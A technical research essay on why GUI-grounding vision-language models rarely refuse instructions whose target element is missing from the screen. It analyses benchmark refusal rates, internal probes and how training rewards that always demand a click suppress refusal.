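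The refusal rates in Chinese are similar, at 38.1% for UI-TARS-7B, 37.6% for UGround-7B and 37.5% for Aguvis-7B. Among models that appear only in GUI-HalluBench, the English rates are 25.1% for SeeClick, 62.5% for both GUI-Actor-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, 66.7% for Claude's computer-use system, and 71.6% for Google's Project Mariner, which runs on Gemini 2.0.

Sampling error can't explain these gaps. UI-TARS-7B refused none of 900 instructions in one test and about 250 of 600 in the other.

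The difference in prompts should make refusals more common on VenusBench-GD than on GUI-HalluBench, because only the standard VenusBench-GD prompt offers a way to refuse. Such an offer may well matter for general-purpose models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused none of the 54 absent-target instructions in OSWorld-G but 18.1% of those in VenusBench-GD. If its true rate were 18.1% on both, the chance of seeing no refusals on OSWorld-G would be about one in 50,000. Zhou and colleagues used the specialised models' own prompts, some of which may not have mentioned refusal. That could help explain the zeros on VenusBench-GD, but not why the same models did so much better on GUI-HalluBench, where the prompt doesn't mention refusal either.

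Different rules for detecting refusals could explain the gap between the two tests, but this seems unlikely. GUI-HalluBench accepts any clear wording, while VenusBench-GD accepts only the prescribed form, so if UI-TARS-7B refused in words 40% of the time on both, it could score 40% on the first and zero on the second. But Xie and colleagues reported that models trained for computer use consistently produced no refusals, so they would have had to miss such replies too. It would also be odd for models trained to output coordinates to switch to prose when the prompt forbids it.

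Malformed output seems a more plausible explanation. UI-TARS, UGround and Aguvis normally return a point or a click, but GUI-HalluBench calls for a box. The scoring system may have counted replies without a readable box as refusals. That would break the benchmark's rules, but the small language model that judged unclear cases may not have applied them strictly.

If the scoring did make this mistake, it would also make it on instructions with a real target, and the published figures are consistent with that. UI-TARS-7B located 50.8% of the real targets, so up to 49.2% of its replies to those instructions could have been unreadable, which is more than the 41.1% counted as refusals when the target was missing. The same is true of UGround, Aguvis, CogAgent, OS-Atlas and SeeClick. The GUI-HalluBench results therefore don't show that any of these six models can tell a missing element from a real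 one, because each could have a false refusal rate as high as its refusal rate. But Jedi-7B's refusal rate and accuracy add up to 106.8%, so it refused missing targets at least 6.8 points more often than real ones. The same calculation gives a margin of at least 30 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap with VenusBench-GD. An icon that is missing altogether should be easier to notice than a near-miss, and InternVL3.5-8B and GPT-4o both do much better on GUI-HalluBench. Qwen3-VL-8B scores about the same on both, so near-misses aren't much harder for every model. However, OSWorld-G also includes elements that are missing altogether, such as the Firefox icon, and UI-TARS-7B refused none of them. If only ten of OSWorld-G's 54 absent-target items were as easy as those in GUI-HalluBench, a model that refuses 41.1% of such items would refuse none of the ten only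 about once in 200 tries.

Different versions of a model sometimes share a name. For example, Xie and colleagues specify UGround-V1-7B, while the other two papers list only UGround-7B. A mix-up could affect one or two rows of the table, but the GUI-HalluBench rate is about 30 to 40 points higher for all six grounding models. The other versions of UI-TARS in VenusBench-GD, the 72B model and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, also refuse almost nothing.

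The figures that Zhang and colleagues published also contain mistakes. They list an average of 39.1% for UGround-7B, but its four scores average about 45%. In a separate breakdown by platform, Qwen3-VL-8B has 58.1% on mobile, 62.2% on desktop and 67.8% on the web. The main results give the same three figures for its score for listing the elements on a screen, its English accuracy on real targets and its English refusal rate. Two of the three platform figures for UI-TARS-7B also repeat unrelated numbers from the main results. This looks like a copying error. It is a reason to trust the refusal rates less, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

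For UI-TARS, UGround and Aguvis, a refusal rate near zero is therefore better supported than one near 40%. Two separate groups found near-zero rates using different test items, and their results for OS-Atlas and Jedi are also close. The main doubt is whether the models sometimes refused in a form that neither group counted.

The models' raw replies would resolve most of this disagreement, because they would show whether UI-TARS-7B wrote "no such icon" or something unreadable. Anyone can generate new replies, since the three models are free to download and the benchmarks are public. The quickest check would be to apply GUI-HalluBench's refusal rules to replies to its roughly 800 instructions with a real target. If UI-TARS-7B also "refuses" about 40% of those, the conflict comes from the scoring. Rerunning the GUI-HalluBench items with the VenusBench-GD prompt, and scoring the replies by both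 sets of rules, would then separate the effects of the prompt, the scoring and the items.

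## Can the models tell that the element is missing?

A model that clicks the mail icon when asked for Firefox may be doing so for one of two reasons. On the perception explanation, the model doesn't detect that Firefox is missing, so it picks the best match it finds, and nothing in its processing marks that match as bad. On the expression explanation, its processing contains the information that Firefox is missing, but it returns a position anyway because its prompt or training calls for one.

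If a model can't see that the element is missing, it should do no better when asked only whether the element is there, and its internal activity should look the same whether the element is present or missing. Clearer images should help. If the model can tell but doesn't say so, it should often answer the yes-or-no question correctly, its internal activity should differ between the two cases, and changing the permitted answers should change the refusal rate a lot. Both explanations can be true of the same model for different items, since a missing Firefox icon is easier to notice than a label in the wrong corner.

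### Asking a yes-or-no question instead

The most direct test comes from Kwak, Yoon and colleagues at Samsung SDS. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes their system, which can run a separate feasibility check, before it locates anything, on whether an agent can carry out the instruction on this screen. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the screenshots and instructions from OSWorld-G and asked only for a yes or no, without coordinates. They tested all 54 absent-target items and all 510 valid ones, so they could also report false refusals.

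They tried three prompts. The basic one asked whether the screen had "the proper spot" to execute the instruction. The reasoning prompt also told the model to write its reasoning before the answer. The third added rules, mainly that the model must answer yes if it sees "even tiny information" suggesting the instruction could work. They also ran the reasoning prompt on enlarged screenshots.

| Condition | Refusal rate | False refusal rate | Gap |
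|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 68.5% | 6.3% | 62.2 points |
| Reasoning | 72.2% | 9.9% | 62.3 points |
| Reasoning with rules | 68.5% | 3.3% | 65.2 points |
| Reasoning, image at double size | 78.0% | 5.3% | 72.7 points |
| Reasoning, image at triple size | 74.1% | 6.9% | 67.2 points |

The gap exceeds 60 points in every condition, so Gemini was clearly comparing the instruction with the screen. When Xie and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the same elements, it refused only 21 of the 54 absent-target instructions (38.9%), compared with 37 under the basic yes-or-no prompt. For at least 16 items, it reported the absence when asked only about that, but not when asked for a position. Even if the two sets of refusals overlapped as little as possible, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 30 tries.

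This favours the expression explanation, but the comparison is loose. Kwak and colleagues took the 38.9% from the earlier paper and did not rerun that test themselves. Their prompt explicitly allows a "no", and the locating prompt may not have offered any way to refuse, so the gain could come from permission to decline and not from separating the questions. (Permission may not be enough by itself. Gemini refused only 40.7% of the near-misses in VenusBench-GD, where the standard prompt does offer a refusal code, though near-misses are probably harder.)

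The two teams' set-ups also differed in ways that clearly matter. Gemini's OSWorld-G total was 28.2% in the Samsung team's own locating run, compared with about 45% in the earlier paper, though Google may have updated the model in between. The evidence also comes from only one model and 54 items. Gemini refused most often of the thirteen models that Xie and colleagues tested, so its answers are a poor guide to how UI-TARS would answer the same question.

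Kwak and colleagues attribute the result to making the model "think before you act", which they say counters a bias toward action. Their own figures offer little support for this. The basic prompt included no request for written reasoning, yet it produced the same 68.5% as the rules prompt they chose for their final system. Gemini may have reasoned privately in both cases, but the written reasoning added little.

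Doubling the image size raised the refusal rate and nearly halved the false refusal rate. The rules had lowered both rates, as one would expect if they simply made the model more likely to accept any instruction, but that kind of change can't move the two rates in opposite directions. Larger images make small text and icons easier to read, so some of the earlier mistakes were probably failures of perception. Correct refusals rose by only about three items, while false refusals fell by about 23. Even in this best condition, Gemini accepted about 12 of the 54 instructions that had no target.

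### Do models that read the screen better refuse more?

Zhang and colleagues favour the perception explanation. GUI-HalluBench includes both trick questions and a parsing test, in which the model must list every icon and piece of text on a screen and give a box for each. The parsing score averages three measures over English and Chinese: how many real elements the model found, how many of its boxes matched a real element, and how well its descriptions fitted. Models with better parsing scores also did better on the trick questions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor parsing leads to hallucination.

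Their evidence is a rank correlation. To calculate one, sort the models from worst to best on each test and compare their positions. If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Parsing has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the overall hallucination score, but with the refusal rate alone the correlation is 0.51 in English and 0.68 in Chinese. Half of the overall score is accuracy on real targets, and a model that is good at drawing boxes around every element should also be able to draw a box around one.

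Those figures match a calculation over 13 entries, including two models that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on parsing and refusal examples together. For the eleven original models, the correlation between parsing and refusal is 0.33 in English and 0.46 in Chinese. Neither figure is good evidence of a relationship, because with eleven models, unrelated scores produce a correlation stronger than about 0.62, positive or negative, one time in twenty.

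GPT-4o shows that a model can parse screens poorly and still refuse often. It was second worst of the eleven models at parsing, and only 4.3% of the boxes it drew on English screens matched a real element. Yet it had the second-highest English refusal rate, 69.4%. This makes sense, because a model can notice that none of the icons on a screen is PowerPoint without knowing exactly where each icon's edges are.

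Even a strong correlation across a dozen models would not show that better parsing causes more refusal. The models differ in age, general training and ability to follow unfamiliar instructions, and any of these could affect both scores. Parsing and refusing also both require an output other than a single click, so a model whose training has left it able to produce only clicks will do badly at both, however well it perceives the screen. Zhang and colleagues left the parsing scores of SeeClick, Aguvis and UGround blank for roughly this reason. An experiment could test this directly by improving one model's parsing, changing nothing else, and measuring refusal before and after. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning doesn't do this because it taught parsing and refusal at once.

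The evidence that models perceive screens poorly is stronger. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested 19 models on 994 instructions that identify an element by its relation to another, such as the one to the right of Save. Each instruction has a twin with a different relation, so every screenshot has two candidates. The best model clicked the correct one about 32% of the time. Depending on the model, the click missed both candidates on 60% to 92% of items. When the researchers marked both candidates on the screenshot, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, so its main difficulty was finding the elements rather than understanding the relation.

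A model that often can't find visible elements has a weak basis for concluding that one is missing. Still, every item in this test has a target, and a click that lands slightly off counts as a miss even if the model identified the right element. Jahin and Parvez also report a rank correlation of 0.74 between their benchmark and ScreenSpot-Pro, which they sensibly call exploratory with only ten models.

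### Where the wrong clicks land

When models fail to refuse a near-miss in VenusBench-GD, they typically point at the region the instruction names or pick an element that doesn't fit the description. Zhou and colleagues think the models rely too much on the instruction and don't check it enough against the image.

They found a related error on valid instructions. When a description combines colour, shape and position, models often choose an element that matches only one striking feature. A model that works this way returns the best partial match whether or not a full match exists. It might be able to detect the mismatch if prompted to check for one, but nothing in the task prompts it to.

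Huang and colleagues call this "premise-blind execution". They distinguish it from the behavior of the agents described earlier, which mention the problem in their written reasoning and then click anyway. Those cases are visible expression failures. But neither team reports how often each kind of error occurs, and the location of a wrong click isn't enough to tell them apart.

One control experiment shows that a model can point to an element with no visual evidence of it. Jahin and Parvez gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B their instructions with a blank canvas in place of the screenshot. Its accuracy fell from 22.0% to 6.5%, as it should, but on about 65 items the model still returned a position where the element would have been. Apparently, it could guess these positions from the wording of the instruction and the usual layout of screens.

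The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused no more often than the ordinary version, although it did better on the other advanced tasks in VenusBench-GD. If the model could tell that the element was missing and merely answered too hastily, time to think should have helped, so this result counts somewhat against the expression explanation. However, the two versions were trained differently, and a model can think at length about where to click without considering whether the target exists.

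### Signs of absence inside the models

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity instead of its answer. Each layer of a vision-language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether an object is in the picture. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may still not use it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which tests hazard detection on construction sites, repeats this standard caveat for its own probes.

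Most of this work uses photographs. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), probes detected whether an object was present with about 95% accuracy, while the model's own answers were about 81% accurate. The paper attributes the gap to the final layer, which turns hidden states into words and favours objects that often occur together, such as a television and a laptop. Some gap is expected, though, because the researchers trained the probes on exactly this task. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) likewise trains a separate detector of visual absence for each model and tests it on questions about objects and their relations.

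Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine models questions about photographs and then replaced each photograph with a plain black image. Probes told the black images from the real ones at least 99% of the time in every model. Yet the share of questions to which a model invented an answer ranged from 1.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 99.4% for Molmo2-4B. In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable and substantially changed the model's output probabilities, but the model still made up an answer. (Earlier versions of the paper put this at 75.9%, because they counted many explicit refusals as invented answers.)

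An all-black image is much easier to detect than one missing icon among forty. In another test, closer to the problem on screens, they replaced the photograph with an unrelated one that contained none of the objects in the question. The models still said those objects were there in 9.7% to 54.2% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in only 15.1% of cases, but it refused none of the 54 absent-target instructions in OSWorld-G. An unrelated photograph is an easier test than a plausible screenshot, but the expression explanation predicts this difference between answering in words and giving a position.

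The probabilities that a model assigns to different positions seem less useful. *AnswerMap* (2026) uses a model's answer probabilities to map where in a photograph the model places the thing described. A blank image gives a flat map, but a photograph substituted from another example gives a map that peaks somewhere in that photograph.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,413 scenes that did not contain the target. A Qwen model's map of where to search had an average correlation of 0.45 with where people looked while searching, and 0.19 with where people looked while viewing the scenes freely. Searching the likely places is sensible, and people do it too before they report that the target is absent, so a confident map doesn't mean that the target is present.

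Methods that judge a click by its consistency can miss an error when a model repeatedly clicks the same wrong element. *SafeGround* (2026) estimates a grounding model's uncertainty from the spread of its repeated predictions. If ten attempts to click a missing Firefox icon all landed on the mail icon, the spread would be small, and so would the estimated uncertainty. *SafeGround*'s tests use ScreenSpot-Pro, where every target is present. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) looks inside a grounding model to identify which attention heads (small units that select which parts of the input to use) matter most for locating elements. Its accuracy figures also come from benchmarks without absent targets.

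Huang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on screenshots. They had other models rewrite valid instructions to conflict with themselves or with the screen, and kept the screenshots the same. They then compared the model's hidden states for the valid and conflicting versions, just before it began its answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a single direction accounted for up to 73% of the variation in these differences when the instruction conflicted with the screen, and up to 55% when it conflicted with itself.

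The researchers used such directions as a switch. When the hidden state was similar enough to the pattern for a conflict, their software nudged later hidden states towards ending the task. With this switch and a prompt to check the instruction first, five models' average success on conflicting instructions rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while their success on valid ones fell only from 75.8% to 73.2%. When they removed the switch and applied the nudge to every instruction, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on valid instructions dropped from 76.8% to 29.2%. The switch therefore separated many of the valid instructions from the conflicting ones, using only the model's own hidden states.

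On instructions that conflicted with the screen, the prompt alone raised the success rate of UI-Venus-1.5-8B, a specialised model, from 2% to 4%. The prompt and the switch together raised it to 67%.

The switch might detect odd wording rather than a mismatch with the screen, since the conflicting instructions were all rewrites. A test on the near-misses from VenusBench-GD partly addresses this concern. Without recalibration, the method raised refusal from 19.2% to 73.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 12.8% to 86.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and from 26.8% to 42.1% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. But the valid instructions in this test came from a different benchmark of phone tasks, and success on those tasks hardly changed. A switch that responded to the general style of VenusBench-GD instructions, valid or not, could produce the same figures.

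Before any intervention in that test, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 19.2% of the near-misses and UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused 26.8%. Zhou and colleagues had reported 63.8% and 0.2%, respectively, for models with the same names. The difference is most likely due to the answer format. Agents in the newer work can choose an action that ends the task, while the original benchmark requires [-1,-1] or a set phrase. If so, the newer format made Qwen refuse far less and UI-TARS far more on the same kind of item, without changing what either could see. However, neither team gives a false refusal rate for these runs, so some of UI-TARS's extra refusals may have been indiscriminate.

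## Why does training a model to point make it point at something every time?

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the hidden states of several models differed between possible and impossible instructions, yet the models mostly acted on both. A plausible reason is that developers usually teach grounding with examples that all have a target. On these examples, a model that always points does at least as well as one that first checks whether the target is there.

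### When every training answer is a position

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a bracket, a digit or a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the correct answer, where p is the probability the model assigned to each. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss.

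Suppose the correct answer to "open Thunderbird" is (0.49, 0.95). Every answer in the training data starts with the same opening bracket, so the model can learn to produce it without using the screenshot. A refusal such as "No such icon" starts with a different token, and training on each example makes that token slightly less probable. The digits take longer to learn because they depend on where the element is. The model should therefore learn the form of the answer early and spend the rest of training learning which numbers to fill in.

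An experiment in *GUI-Actor* is consistent with this explanation. Its developers froze a general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and trained only a small added component that selects a region of the screen. The resulting model located 73.5% of the targets on ScreenSpot, compared with 55.3% for the original model and 88.3% for a fully trained version. They suggest that the original model already perceived screens well, and that training a model to write coordinates may mostly teach it to convert what it perceives into numbers.

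Adding a few refusals to the data doesn't change the incentives much. If 2% of the examples are refusals, a model that ignores the screen does best by giving refusal a probability of 2% every time. Its average loss on the choice between refusing and pointing is then

−0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.10

Perfect detection of absent targets would reduce this loss from 0.10 to zero, so the model can gain at most 0.10 by learning to check whether the target is present. By comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 values for each of two coordinates has a loss of 2 ln 1000, or about 13.8, so nearly all the early improvement comes from learning positions.

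Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with rare actions while developing Ant Group's first UI-Venus models. In one set of phone tasks in their data, 60% of the actions are clicks, 0.17% are long presses, and 0.13% report an answer to the user. They write in *UI-Venus Technical Report* that models often struggled to learn such rare actions, so they made extra training examples of them.

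### A reward that no refusal can earn

Reinforcement learning rewards any point inside the button instead of requiring one exact string of digits, but the usual reward doesn't account for refusal either.

GTA1 is a clear case. Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025), in *GTA1*, trained a 7B model and a 32B model with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model produces eight answers to each instruction. Each answer gets a reward r of 1 for a hit and 0 for anything else. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

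A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable.

Suppose two of the eight answers hit the Thunderbird icon, five miss, and one is a refusal. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each hit has an A of +1.73, while the five misses and the refusal each have −0.58. If all eight answers fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Because every instruction in the training data has a target, a refusal can never score above its group's average, and it becomes less probable whenever another answer in the group is a hit.

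The 70,000 training examples came from existing collections of screenshots with annotated boxes. Savarese and colleagues ran a program that detects screen elements and dropped any example whose box didn't sufficiently overlap a detected element. This filter was sensible because animations and slow rendering can leave a box over an empty part of the screen, and training on that example would reward the model for clicking on nothing. But the procedure needs a box for every instruction, and an instruction whose target is absent has none.

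The prompt for the 7B model also rules out refusal, because it ends by telling the model to output "the coordinate pair exactly". Savarese and colleagues tried rewarding the model for writing out its reasoning first, but accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was higher without it (50.1% against 46.9%), so the final model outputs the coordinates directly.

UI-Venus used a slightly different reward:

R = w₁ × format + w₂ × hit

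The format term is 1 if the answer follows the required syntax, the hit term applies the usual point-in-box rule, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. A refusal in words breaks the syntax, so it gets no reward. A code such as a row of −1s might pass as a box, but it would get only w₁, the same as a well-formed miss. A well-formed click gets at least w₁, plus w₂ if it hits.

Gu and colleagues selected about 107,000 examples from 627,000 public ones. They estimated that about 40% of the public data was flawed, so annotators removed ambiguous instructions, moved misplaced boxes and rewrote meaningless instructions. This cleaning improves clicking, but it also leaves very few bad instructions in the training data.

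Specialised models have near-zero refusal rates. This is better described as the result of learning the task as their developers defined it, which left out absent targets, than as overfitting, the cause Zhou and colleagues give. Always pointing is the best possible policy under the reward the models trained on. Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones of the same kind, but these models locate elements well on screens they have never seen.

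Adding absent targets to the training data may not be enough for reinforcement learning to teach refusal if the model almost never refuses to begin with. Kim and colleagues met the same obstacle with drags. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model from which GTA1-7B started, refused two of the 900 near-misses in VenusBench-GD. At that rate, only about one in 57 absent-target instructions would get a refusal in a group of eight answers. Sampling doesn't necessarily add much variety, either. In *GUI-Actor*'s tests, most repeated answers from models that write coordinates were almost identical, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666).

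### How strong must the evidence of absence be?

Suppose now that some training instructions do lack a target, and that a refusal earns 1 when it is correct. Let a be the probability that the target is absent, given everything the model can tell from the screen and the instruction. Let c be the probability that its best click is right if the target is present. The expected rewards are

click: (1 − a) × c

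refuse: a

Refusing is better when a > (1 − a)c, which is the same as

a/(1 − a) > c

The left-hand side is the odds that the target is absent. If c is 0.5, refusing is better once a exceeds one third. If c is 0.9, a must exceed 47%. Neither threshold looks demanding, but a also depends on how common absent targets were in training. By Bayes' rule,

a/(1 − a) = [π/(1 − π)] × L

where π is the share of training instructions without a target. L measures the evidence: how many times likelier the model would be to see what it sees if the target were absent than if it were present. With 2% absent targets, π/(1 − π) is 1/49. If c is 0.5, refusing is better only when L exceeds 0.5 × 49, or about 25.

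Suppose 200 of 10,000 instructions have no target, and the model finds no matching icon on 90% of the screens without the target and on 9% of those with it, so that L is 10. The model then finds no match 180 times when the target is absent and 882 times when it is present. Refusing in all of these cases would be right 180 times. Clicking on the best guess would be right in half of the 882, or 441, so the model should click even though it found no match. If it failed to find a match on only 3% of the screens with a target, clicking would be right 147 times, and refusing would be better.

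The table shows the value of L that refusal requires for other combinations.

| Absent targets in training | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| 0.1% | 100 | 500 | 899 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 24.5 | 44.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The top row describes GTA1 and the first UI-Venus models. Their training included no absent targets, so even a perfect view of the screen would not lead them to refuse when the element is missing.

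The columns also show that a model following this rule would refuse difficult valid instructions more readily than easy ones. When c is low, as it might be for a tiny icon in professional software, the model loses little by refusing because its click would probably have missed anyway. If half of its training instructions had no target, it would refuse some difficult instructions even when the evidence favoured the target being present.

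A threshold that suits the training mix can also be wrong elsewhere. Targets are absent in 14.6% of VenusBench-GD items. With c at 0.5, the best policy for that benchmark is to refuse when L exceeds about 3, compared with about 25 for a training mix with 2% absent targets. A model trained on the 2% mix would therefore refuse too rarely on the benchmark, though perhaps not in an agent whose planner seldom sends it absent targets.

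The rule assumes that correct refusals and correct clicks are worth the same, and that a wrong click costs no more than a false refusal. If a wrong click instead costs k points and a false refusal still costs nothing, refusing is better when

a/(1 − a) > [c − k(1 − c)] ÷ (1 + k)

For k = 1 and c = 0.9, the right-hand side falls from 0.9 to 0.4. For k = 1 and c = 0.5, it falls to zero, and the model should refuse whenever there is any chance the target is absent. Neither GTA1 nor the first UI-Venus included such a penalty.

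The rule also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest reward and that the model weighs evidence correctly. Neither is perfectly true in practice. A model might fail to refuse when the rule favours refusal, or might keep refusing out of habits from earlier training even when the rule favours never refusing. The rule predicts which way the reward will shift the model's behaviour, but the actual refusal rate also depends on the model's initial behaviour and how long it was trained with that reward.

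Supervised fine-tuning leads to a different threshold. A model that learned the probabilities perfectly would give refusal a probability of a. If it always outputs the most probable kind of answer, it refuses when a exceeds one half, regardless of how good its best click is. If 2% of targets are absent, L must exceed 49 for the model to refuse, about twice the figure for reinforcement learning at c = 0.5.

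### Choosing among patches of the image

A model that writes coordinates as text could in principle write "No such icon" instead. Some models have a more basic obstacle. GUI-Actor divides the screenshot into small patches and gives each patch a raw score, αᵢ, for how well it matches the instruction. It then converts the scores into shares:

aᵢ = exp(αᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

This conversion, called softmax, produces positive shares that add up to 1. At least one patch always has the largest share, even if every patch is a poor match.

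Softmax also removes the information that would be most useful for refusing, which is how well the patches match overall. If a screen has four patches with raw scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the best patch gets a share of 94.8%. If every score drops by 4, to 1, −3, −3 and −3, all the patches match less well, but the best one still gets 94.8%. A high share means only that a patch matches better than the others on the same screen, so the mail icon could get one when Firefox is absent.

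Adding absent-target examples to the training data would not fix this by itself. For a valid instruction, GUI-Actor's training target divides a total of 1 evenly among the patches that overlap the annotated box, giving each of them a value pᵢ and every other patch zero. The loss on the patches is

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/aᵢ)

If there is no box, every pᵢ is zero, so the loss is zero whatever scores the model gives the patches. The model would learn nothing about scoring patches from the example.

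One solution, which GUI-Actor does not use, is to add a "none" option with its own score. If that score is 3, the best patch in the first case gets 84% and "none" gets 11%. In the second case, the best patch gets 12% and "none" gets 88%. The absolute level of the scores now matters, and examples where the element is absent can have a proper training target, with "none" at 1 and every patch at 0.

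GUI-Actor first writes a text response, such as a click command, with a special marker where the coordinates would go. The software then uses the patch scores to fill in the position. The model could therefore refuse by leaving out the marker, but its training data consists of commands that contain one, so the argument about supervised fine-tuning applies here too.

GUI-Actor-7B's 62.5% refusal rate on GUI-HalluBench can't have come from the patch scores. The model may have refused in words, or the benchmark may have miscounted its normal responses as refusals because they contain a marker instead of box coordinates.

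GUI-Actor can also run a separate verifier, a small model that takes the screenshot with a red circle around a candidate position and judges whether that position fits the instruction. The verifier checks up to 20 candidates, starting with the one with the largest share, and accepts the first whose score passes a threshold (0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.8 on the easier tests). Unlike softmax shares, the verifier's scores can all be low, so a system could refuse when no candidate passes.

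However, *GUI-Actor* uses the verifier only to choose better positions, and tests it on benchmarks in which every target is present. The verifier's negative training examples also come from instructions that have a target, each paired with a wrong position, which is either the centre of another element on the same screen or a random point. The verifier has therefore been trained to reject the mail icon when the instruction was for something else on that screen. This should help when Firefox is absent, but elements that closely resemble the missing target may be harder to reject.

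### Do models refuse less after training to point?

If this account is right, a general-purpose model should refuse less often after developers train it only on valid instructions. The table compares some grounding models with the models they came from, using the English instructions in VenusBench-GD.

| Original model | Trained model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Basic accuracy before | Basic accuracy after |
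|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 78.1% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 18.1% | 0% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jedi-7B | 18.1% | 11.0% | 57.4% | 54.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GTA1-7B | 0.2% | 0% | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | GTA1-32B | 0% | 0% | 69.6% | 78.9% |

Gu and colleagues name the starting models for UI-Venus in their report, and Savarese and colleagues name those for GTA1 in theirs. The evidence for Jedi comes from *GUI-Actor*, which lists it among the models based on Qwen2.5-VL. Holo1.5-72B refuses nothing, so it would be the most extreme case if it also came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It plausibly did, but Zhou and colleagues don't name its starting model, so the comparison is weak evidence.

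The comparisons are fair only if both models in a pair had a way to refuse. Savarese and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, like its 7B version, never refused on OSWorld-G, so even the original model probably points nearly every time unless the prompt gives it an alternative. Further training could make the model less likely to use that alternative.

GTA1-7B may have had no alternative to pointing, because its own prompt, which Zhou and colleagues probably used, rules out refusal. The 32B model's prompt tells it to perform actions on the screen and doesn't mention refusal. The models GTA1 was trained from already refused almost nothing, so these two rows would be weak evidence about the effect of training whatever the prompt.

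Savarese and colleagues report that on OSWorld-G, GTA1-32B refused none of the 54 refusal examples, while its starting model, OpenCUA-32B, refused four (7.4%). A drop is what we would expect from the reward, but a difference of four refusals could easily be chance.

The UI-Venus comparison is more informative. UI-Venus-Ground-72B could hardly have scored 51.3% under strict scoring without a prompt that told it how to refuse. The 7B model is from the same family, and the benchmark's developers are part of the UI-Venus team, so they very probably used the same prompt for both. If so, UI-Venus-Ground-7B was told how to refuse and failed to do so 900 times, while its starting model refused 163 times. Results with Chinese instructions followed the same pattern, falling from 67.4% to 43.3% for the 72B model and from 13.8% to zero for the 7B model.

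At 72B, the refusal rate on absent targets fell by 26.8 points from Qwen2.5-VL to UI-Venus. Training UI-Venus not to refuse valid instructions could have also reduced its correct refusals, but this can't explain the whole drop if valid items came with the same option to refuse, which is uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL-72B located 75.8% of the basic targets, so it refused at most 24.2% of them, and the false refusal rate can't have fallen by more than 24.2 points. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the drop either, because an increase in c from 0.76 to 0.83 raises the threshold for refusing by only about a tenth.

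Jedi-7B refused less often than its starting model, even though its training included refusal examples. For UI-Venus-1.5, Ant Group kept the first version's point-in-box reward but started from Qwen3-VL, added examples with absent targets and included the [-1,-1] option in the training prompt. Compared with Zhou and colleagues' figures for the original Qwen models, the refusal rate rose from 25.6% to 73.1% for the 30B-A3B model and fell from 63.8% to 61.6% for the 8B model.

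So training a model to point doesn't have to reduce refusal, even with much the same reward, if the training also includes examples where refusing is correct. But Ant Group also added a long training stage on screen data and merged three specialised models into one, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of those examples. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same valid instructions, add instructions with absent targets for only one copy, and give both the same way to refuse.

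### Why did the larger UI-Venus model keep so many refusals?

The two sizes of UI-Venus-Ground had the same reward and training data but different base models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused more than four times as often as the 7B version, so the 7B model had far fewer refusals for training to remove.

The 7B model also trained for longer than the 72B model. Gu and colleagues list ten passes through the data for the 7B model and one for the 72B model, with the same learning rate and batch size. With about 107,000 examples in batches of 128, that is roughly 8,400 updates for the smaller model and 840 for the larger one.

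By a rough calculation, these two differences could account for the result. At 72B, one pass cut the odds of refusing from 3.6 to 1.05, or to about 30% of their original value. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started with odds of only 0.22. One equally strong pass would have left it refusing about 6% of the time, or on 55 of the 900 instructions. After five such passes, the expected number of refusals would have been less than half of one. The later passes were probably weaker than the first, because the model learns nothing from groups in which every answer hits the target, but with ten passes, they could have been much weaker and still brought refusals close to zero.

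Size may also help directly, if larger models are better at following a prompt that differs from their training. But size alone is not enough, since UI-TARS-72B and Holo1.5-72B never refused, though they may not have had the option.

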